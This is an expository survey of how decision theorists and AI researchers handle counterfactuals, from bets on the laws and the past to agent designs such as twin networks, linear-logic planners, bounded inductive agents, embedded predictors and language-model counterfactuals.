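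Supposing that the agent raises a hand makes H more likely. If the main prize is large enough compared with the bonus, raising the hand is therefore better in the other bet too. No method of supposing acts that starts from one set of probabilities and gives impossible combinations no weight can support both desired choices for every size of prize.

One way out, proposed in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, is to give some weight to impossible worlds by adding them to the standard account of counterfactuals, as philosophers have done for counterpossibles. You could then suppose that your hand is down while the laws (L) and the past (H) stay fixed, but you would be reasoning about a contradiction.

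### Fusco's defense

Fusco instead questions whether the agent has the same probabilities in both bets. A bet's possible winnings can change how likely the agent thinks they are to perform each act, and that can change how likely they think H is.

The standard example is Death in Damascus. You learn that Death plans to collect your soul and works from an appointment book written weeks ago. You can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and you are nearly certain that the book names whichever city you choose. As you lean toward Aleppo, you grow more confident that Death will be there, so Damascus starts to look better. Your probabilities change even though you have learned nothing new about the book.

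Fusco treats the laws as a predictor of this kind. An agent inclined to raise its hand in the laws bet becomes more confident of H, while an agent inclined to keep its hand down in the larger past bet becomes more confident that H is false. Elga's proof combines inequalities from the two bets, and this step fails if the inequalities describe different probabilities.

This blocks the proof, but a shift in confidence does not by itself give the right answer in the laws bet. If you become almost certain that you will raise your hand, you also become almost certain that H is true. If you then hold H fixed while supposing that your hand stays down, L has to be false, so betting against L again looks attractive. A defender of CDT still needs a way to let H vary when supposing the other act in the laws bet.

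### Holding each fixed, but not both

Gallow wants to say both that the laws would have held if you had acted differently and that the past would have been the same. His account uses causal models like Pearl's. For a bet on the laws, the model has one variable for your bet, one for whether there is a miracle, and one for your winnings, which depend on the other two. To find out what would have happened if you had bet the other way, we change the bet and leave "no miracle" as it is. For a bet on the past, we use a different model, which replaces the miracle variable with one for the initial state of the universe.

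Gallow tests whether a model is correct by checking whether changing one variable reliably changes another in nearby possible worlds. This test seems to count against him by making miracles depend on which bet you take, since on Lewis's account the nearest worlds where you bet differently all contain miracles. Gallow replies that we must also consider slightly different ways of making the same bet, which on Lewis's account need miracles too, so miracles don't depend on which bet you take.

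He supports this method with a historical example. If Jesus had not been born, there would have been no Catholic Church and no Defenestration of Prague in 1618. But Jesus's birth didn't guarantee the defenestration, because a slightly different birth could have led to a very different history. To see this, we have to consider other possible worlds where Jesus was born.

Gallow's method gives the sensible answer for the bet on state c, which is to take the $10, because the initial state stays c if you switch bets. Its answer is less comfortable in Ahmed's past bet, where you don't know whether H is true. Holding H fixed makes keeping your hand down worth $9 more, as it did for Lewis. Gallow's account therefore supports the pair of choices that Elga's proof seemed to rule out.

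It can do this because it never puts the laws and the past in the same model. In a correct model, every combination of the variables' values must be possible. A single model therefore can't contain your bet, the miracle and the initial state, because the actual laws and initial state together rule out the other bet. Gallow has an independent reason for this requirement. Suppose a die lands on 5, which is both high and odd. If we treated "high" and "odd" as separate variables, we could conclude that the die would still have landed odd if it had not landed high.

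Gallow holds that the laws would have been the same and that the past would have been the same, but his account doesn't determine whether both would have been, or whether to take a bet on both at once. He argues that two things can each be outside your control while their combination is not. Suppose you leave a coin unflipped. You couldn't have made it land heads, and you couldn't have made it land tails, but you could have made it land one way or the other by flipping it.

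The last of Schwarz's eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* concerns combined bets. Suppose one bet wins you a dollar if the laws hold and loses you a dollar if they don't, and a second bet does the same for the initial state. Gallow says you should accept each bet. If someone then offers you a single bet that pays the total of the two, it is hard to see why you should hesitate.

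Gallow replied with another coin example. It can be reasonable to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if a coin you flip doesn't land heads, and equally reasonable to pay 50 cents for the same bet that it won't land tails. But it would be foolish to buy a bet that it will land neither way. The example is correct but doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, because a bet on "neither" isn't the other two bets combined, which would cost a dollar and always pay back a dollar. Gallow called the objection a nice argument and said he was still undecided about the principle behind it.

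Schwarz also expected that two correct models of parts of the world could be combined into a larger one. Gallow thought it worth trying to develop models that allow this. Schwarz answered that success would undermine the theory, because any combined model would have to represent what happens when you switch bets. It would have to include a broken law, a different past or an impossible situation, all of which Gallow had hoped to avoid.

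### Letting the question decide

McNamara keeps causal decision theory but argues that what we should hold fixed depends on the context. Frank and Nancy are debating whether the law is true, so we hold the answer fixed when we imagine a glass of water on the lectern. In a decision, the relevant question is roughly how the outcomes you care about depend causally on what you do. The possible answers to this question must be causally independent of your choice, and each must be compatible with every option.

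In the laws bet, the question is whether L is true, and holding the answer fixed makes raising your hand worth about $1 and keeping it down about nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the closed box, and holding the answer fixed favors taking both boxes.

Ahmed's past bet raises two questions. One is whether H is true, as in the earlier table. But we can also divide the possibilities like this:

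| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | Win $1 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Keep it down | Lose $1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

The payoffs are the same as before. If L is true, H is true when you raise your hand and false when you don't. You are almost certain of L, so this table favors raising your hand.

You can't hold both answers fixed, because some combinations rule out one of your options. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed and allows every way of ranking worlds by similarity. As a result, in his framework, the probability that an act would have an outcome equals the probability of that outcome given the act. In this case, his version of causal decision theory values raising your hand at about $1 and keeping it down at about −$1, so it makes the same recommendation as evidential decision theory.

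The theory gives the answers McNamara wants, but it depends heavily on which questions a problem raises. Another philosopher asked him why Newcomb's problem doesn't also raise the question of whether the predictor is accurate. Holding the predictor's accuracy fixed would favor taking one box. McNamara replied that this accuracy isn't causally independent of your choice, because you have the power to make the prediction wrong. That is a reason to exclude the question, but someone who thinks of the predictor and the laws in the same way could ask why L isn't excluded too. McNamara can answer that your choice has no causal influence on the laws, so his theory still relies on facts about causation to decide which questions are eligible.

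### What settles the counterfactual

These accounts differ in where they look for the right counterfactual as well as in which bets they recommend.

| Account | Bet on the laws | Ahmed's bet on the past | What settles the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Keep your hand down | Keep it down | Which worlds are most similar |
| Dorr | Raise it | Raise it | Which worlds are most similar, with the laws kept |
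| Gallow | Raise it | Keep it down | What causally influences what |
| McNamara | Raise it | Raise it | The questions the choice raises, within causal limits |

Lewis, Dorr and Gallow hold that something other than the decision determines what would have happened, and that the agent then uses that fact to choose. Gallow is the most explicit, since he counts a counterfactual as true when a correct model of the world's causal structure supports it. McNamara holds that the decision helps select the counterfactual, but the answer to the question that counterfactual raises, such as how much money is in the box, still depends on the world.

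Andrew Bacon goes further, arguing that the role of counterfactuals in preference and value fixes what they mean. If he is right, we can't first establish what would have happened and then ask whether it should matter to our choice, because whether a counterfactual is correct depends partly on how it bears on what we have reason to prefer. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes makes the related argument that we can justify a method of evaluating counterfactuals only by showing that its results serve a specific role. Saying that counterfactuals matter for decisions isn't enough.

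This approach explains why a bad bet can count as evidence against an account of counterfactuals. It may also make CDT hard to test. If we select counterfactuals because they lead to sensible choices, those choices can't show that CDT is right. People who disagree about what is sensible, as they do about Newcomb's problem, will also disagree about the counterfactuals.

A related dispute is whether causation adds anything to decision theory beyond counterfactuals. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a decision theory based on counterfactuals differs from CDT and is better. Gallow replies in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that they are the same theory.

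### Breaking a law and breaking logic

Lewis's miracle is impossible under the actual laws, but a world that contains it is consistent. A world with Dorr's slightly different past is also consistent, so philosophers can disagree about which world to use. Jessica Taylor describes a robot that has worked out what its own program returns. There is no consistent world in which that program runs correctly on the same observations and returns something else.

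McNamara's solution also depends on the agent not knowing what it will do. His theory uses only worlds that could be actual as far as the agent knows, and it requires every option to be open in some of them. Ahmed's bettor meets this condition because the bettor is unsure whether the past and the laws lead to a raised hand. The robot has no such world for the action it has ruled out, so when McNamara's theory falls back on conditional probabilities, the robot again gets 0/0.

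## Decision procedures that write the alternatives into the model, 2020 to 2026

A designer can build a robot that compares the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills without first settling whether there is a fact about the bill it leaves behind. The designer can write the missing alternative into the robot's model or give the robot a way to learn without one. Researchers have worked out several such designs, each with a component that determines what the ten-dollar bill is worth to a robot that is going to take the five.

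### Editing the model before reasoning

A reader of Taylor's 2020 post described two approaches to a supposition that conflicts with what an agent knows. One is to add the supposition to the agent's beliefs and build a reasoner that tolerates the contradiction. The other, which includes Pearl's method, is to delete or change some beliefs first, so that an ordinary reasoner can be used without contradiction. Under the second approach, a robot that knows it will take the five would remove that belief, and whatever implies it, before supposing that it takes the ten. The reader preferred this approach, but noted that a tolerant reasoner might work by making the same edits internally.

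Pearl's twin network uses two copies of a causal model with the same background values. We leave one copy unchanged to represent the facts and replace an equation in the other. In the five-and-ten problem, the program's text determines its output, the output determines which bill the robot picks up, and the bill determines the payoff. If we replace the equation for the output with "ten", the second copy gives a payoff of 10. This creates no contradiction, because the program's text no longer determines the output there. A robot that makes this edit for each bill calculates payoffs of 5 and 10, and takes the ten. The value of the untaken bill comes from the payoff equation, which the edit does not change.

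If the program actually returns "five", a robot inside the edited copy could read its own program, work out that it should be holding the five, and find that it is holding the ten. The reader saw no paradox in this, because whoever runs a simulation can start it in any state, and the simulated robot would be wrong to assume that its program had produced that state.

Several edits are usually possible, and they can give different answers. The reader regarded this as design freedom, but granted that it might bother a philosopher who wants a single meaning for counterfactuals in English. That attitude is reasonable for the two bills, where every obvious edit gives 10 for taking the ten, but it is riskier when a counterfactual is part of an AI system's goal. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* discusses an agent that tries to maximize the reward it would have received if things had been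 different. "If things had been different" could refer to a causal intervention, ordinary conditioning or the closest world, and these have different consequences.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a predictive AI system what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world, perhaps because someone deleted it immediately. The supposition can be false, but it must be consistent. If it contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. As a safeguard, the paper proposes having a second copy of the system judge whether revealing the answer would do harm, though this does not make the answer more accurate.

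With model editing, whether the answer is correct therefore depends on the designer's choice of model and edit. Those choices determine a definite answer, and experiments can test some of the equations the edit leaves in place.

A related method treats the agent's intention and its action as separate variables. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "counterfactual policies", which take the action the agent was about to perform as input and return the action it does perform. One such policy does the opposite of what the agent intended. A robot inclined to take the five could notice the inclination, take the ten, and then observe what the ten pays to a robot with that inclination. However, the inclination and the override still form one deterministic program, so the robot needs another edit to ask what would have happened if the override had gone the other way.

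### An action that the agent can use only once

Taylor's 2020 model of the five-and-ten problem uses linear logic, which differs from ordinary logic in that using a premise consumes it. If candy and gum each cost a dollar, someone with one dollar can prove that they can get candy, and can prove that they can get gum, but cannot prove that they can get both, because buying either one uses up the dollar.

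The model has two rules:

```
take_five:  Start  →  End and 5 dollars
take_ten:   Start  →  End and 10 dollars
```

The robot has one Start to consume. It looks for the proof that ends with the most money, finds the one that uses `take_ten`, and carries it out as a plan.

This would be trivial if the robot did not also have source code, so Taylor has each action produce a token that records which bill the robot took. The robot can use that token to infer that its program, M, returns the same choice, but it has no token until it acts. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem had to reason from the agent's code to its action and then to the value of the ten, which Taylor's robot can't do before it acts.

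In this logic, there cannot be a fact about what each bill would yield, because stating both results would use Start twice. But the rules for building proofs let the robot construct a proof of either result. Taylor suggested that the logic describes the territory, where only one thing happens, while the proof system belongs to the map, where both options are open. Unlike the earlier agents that relied on halting oracles, this one does not need an infinite search for proofs, and it handles multi-step decisions more neatly. The approach also works for an agent that does not know its own code, though such an agent cannot use its code to recognize copies of itself.

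Leong blamed the five-and-ten problem on the material conditional, and so objected in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* that avoiding the problem is weak evidence for a formal system. Taylor replied that dealing with spurious proofs was secondary to building a well-defined framework in which an agent has choices and also believes that those choices match the output of a particular machine.

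Taylor added that the five-and-ten problem also causes trouble for EDT, because of the undefined 0/0, and for CDT. CDT gives the ten a value by supposing something physically impossible. This is harmless unless we add a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a violation of physics. The demon never finds one, so it should not affect anyone's choice. But in the robot's model, taking the ten violates physics and sets off the demon, so the ten looks disastrous.

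Taylor's model achieves its stated aim, but it doesn't explain why the value in the `take_ten` rule should be 10. Whether the robot chooses correctly depends on the rules it is given. If a designer wrote 0 instead of 10, the robot would take the five and never discover the error.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an agent faces a series of choices and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each option it takes. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent does not take.

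Before each choice, the agent estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within a certain time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory counts the agent as rational if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

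Suppose the ten is worth 1 and the five 0.5, and the agent takes the five every day and estimates 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the ten and predicts a reward of 1. Because this prediction exceeds the agent's estimate every day, the agent has to test the hypothesis. Every test yields exactly 1, so the shortfall stays at zero, and the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1. Its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, so the share of days on which it takes the five must shrink toward zero.

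A rival hypothesis might recommend the five because it estimates that the ten is worthless. It can promise 0.5 for the five, but its estimate for the ten plays no part in the theory. In Garrabrant's market, a rich trader could keep the price of the ten low without ever losing money. In this theory, a hypothesis can gain control only by promising more than the others, and the agent tests that promise by acting on it.

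Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each day the hypotheses bid for control of the choice, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis can't bid more than the reward it promises or the money it has. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit. Suppose the hypothesis that favors the five has a fortune and bids 0.5, while the one that favors the ten starts with nothing. Once the second has saved 0.6, it can win the auction and collect 1, which lets it bid 1 the next day.

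The theory also handles a problem where knowing the value of every option leads to a contradiction. The first option pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first in this problem, and 0 if it chooses the second. If the agent knows it will choose the first, the second is worth more, and if it knows it will choose the second, the first is worth more. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

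In much of the research on learning from rewards, the reward of 1 that this agent misses every day would count as a loss, called regret, and the agent would be expected to keep its average regret close to zero. No deterministic agent can do that here. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard, partly because keeping regret low can require an agent to reduce the rewards it actually gets.

They also prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that yields at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory also allows many other outcomes in which each agent gets more than it could guarantee for itself.

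This comes closer than the other designs to removing the question of correctness, because the agent only has to check whether a promise holds when it acts on it. But the guarantees apply in the long run and do not cover a choice that an agent faces only once. The agent also has to test bold promises. If a hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 for pressing a dangerous button, and the agent expects less from its other options, it eventually has to press the button. Oesterheld and colleagues want to avoid requiring random exploration, but their tests carry some of the same risk.

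### Agents that predict their own actions

Researchers have tried to make AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, part of the world it models by having it predict its own actions along with its observations. Such an agent can evaluate an action by predicting what tends to follow it, but this requires predictions for actions the agent never takes.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, since the agent could not deliberate about an action with probability zero. The agent's policy is deterministic, so this makes the model inaccurate, which they accept. The requirement gives the agent a definite expected value for taking the ten-dollar bill, but does not ensure that the value is 10.

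An agent of this kind may also have trouble learning from the actions it does take. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study "joint AIXI", which uses a single universal predictor for both its actions and its observations. In their simplest example, the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. The predictor never reliably learns this rule for a certain sequence of actions. No computer program could generate that sequence, and they leave open whether joint AIXI would ever produce one like it. They also show that if we rescale the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions.

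A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it may answer at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves the broader result that a predictor with access to such an oracle can learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence, even if the rest follows no computable rule. For example, it can learn that every second bit repeats the bit before it. If the other bits are an agent's actions and the patterned bits are their results, the predictor can learn to predict the results however the agent chooses its actions.

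These guarantees concern events that happen. If a robot takes the five every day, it can never check the rule "the ten pays 10". Kusum's definitions also allow a hypothesis to predict anything after a history to which it gives probability 0, because those predictions don't affect the probability of any event.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, presents a more detailed theory. It describes agents that have beliefs about whole universes, including themselves. Such an agent evaluates an action by looking at the rewards only in the universes where it takes that action. It acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in. This resembles Taylor's policy-dependent source code, although here the agent follows EDT.

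In one example, two copies of an agent repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Soares and Fallenstein used. Neither knows that the other is a copy. At the start, each agent gives probability α to the other having the same policy, and otherwise treats the two policies as independent. In any round, cooperating raises the agent's payoff by 1 if the other is a copy and lowers it by 1 if not. The agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies.

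Suppose α, the prior probability that the other agent is a copy, is 0.4. Both agents defect at first. Suppose that after some rounds, each agent thinks a randomly chosen policy would have defected every time with probability 0.5. The probability that the other is a copy is now 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57, so both agents start to cooperate and never stop.

Now suppose α is 0.1 and a randomly chosen policy has a 0.25 probability of defecting forever against a defector. However long the agents play, the probability they assign to being copies never rises above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.31, so they always defect. The agents in both pairs really are copies, and neither pair sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. The pairs differ only in their initial probabilities, which determine what each agent expects from cooperating.

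Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large. A universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that favors simple universes will give it more weight. This is a reason to choose a prior with a large α, but the defecting agents' experience would not lead them to it.

### Filling in a probability of zero

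As these agents learn, they become more certain of what they will do. In the limit, they assign probability 0 to the actions they avoid, so the probabilities of results conditional on those actions are again undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them with a "conditional completion". They take a sequence of beliefs that approaches the agent's final beliefs while still giving every action some probability, and use the value that the conditional probabilities approach.

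For example, an agent might give probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting. As ε shrinks to zero, the agent becomes certain that both will cooperate, but it still believes that if it defected, the other player would too. So cooperating is its best choice, and nothing it sees contradicts its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues call this a subjective embedded equilibrium.

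We can use the same method to justify taking the five. Let a robot give probability 1 − ε to taking the five and getting 5, and ε to taking the ten and getting nothing. As ε shrinks, the robot becomes certain that it will take the five, but it still believes that the ten would get it nothing. Given these beliefs, taking the five is its best choice, and its predictions about what happens are all correct. A different series of beliefs would have given the ten its full value, but the definition allows both.

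*Counterfactuals, thick and thin* calls counterfactuals "thin" if they only have to satisfy formal conditions like these. Often several satisfy the conditions, and calling one of them better requires a "thick" concept, such as Pearl's. The paper adds that nobody had formalized a thick concept for uncertainty about logic.

Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter equilibrium, in which all the agents share a distribution q over the universes they consider possible. An agent uses q to predict the result of any action it has no chance of taking. If q includes only universes where bills are worth their face value, the ten is worth 10 and the robot that takes the five is making a mistake. The distribution comes from outside the agents. It might reflect a natural fact, such as genetic kinship, or a designer's rule that an agent will play against itself. Ordinary game theory also depends on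 a choice of this kind, because it assumes that the other players' policies would stay the same if one player did something else.

Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating such counterfactuals requires assumptions. In their theory, whether the evaluations are correct depends on the prior and on q. A preference for simple universes would probably help the robot, since "every bill pays its face value" is a shorter rule than one with an exception for the bill this robot doesn't take.

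### What a language-model agent would have done

Designers also ask what an agent would have done in a different situation. This is easy to answer for a deterministic program, since they can run it on other inputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so designers have to decide what to carry over from the original choice, such as its random draws.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods, one of which works on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces. We can describe the model's choice of each token as adding random noise to its scores and taking the highest total. The token-level method infers what noise could have led to the observed token and reuses it when running the model on a new prompt, which makes the model more likely to choose the same token again.

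The token-level method has trouble when the same token means different things. In the paper's example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. The designer wants to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to face the lion. The method makes the agent more likely to face the lion because it chose to hide from the bear. Similarly, a robot might pick option 2 from a menu where option 1 is a five-dollar bill and option 2 is a ten. If we swapped the two options, the method would make the robot more likely to take the five.

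Pona and colleagues instead add a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or brave. They carry over what the original choice shows about that variable, and then find the actions in the new scene that fit it. In one test, they altered a language model to write biographies of women instead of men and asked what it would have written in place of a given biography. The person's most likely profession changed in 4 percent of cases with their method and in 40 percent with the token-level method.

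That result shows that the method works as intended, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate, because Pona and colleagues built the method to preserve the profession and then measured how often it did. Running the altered model many times would not show which method is more accurate either. Averaged over all the choices the model might originally have made, both methods predict the same overall behavior, and they differ only in what they predict would have replaced a particular biography.

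Correctness now depends on the choice of variable, which a user can define or leave to another language model. The token-level method also needs a designer to fill in gaps. In one game, the new scene had an option that the original lacked, so there was no noise to carry over for it. Pona and colleagues set that noise to zero to run the comparison.
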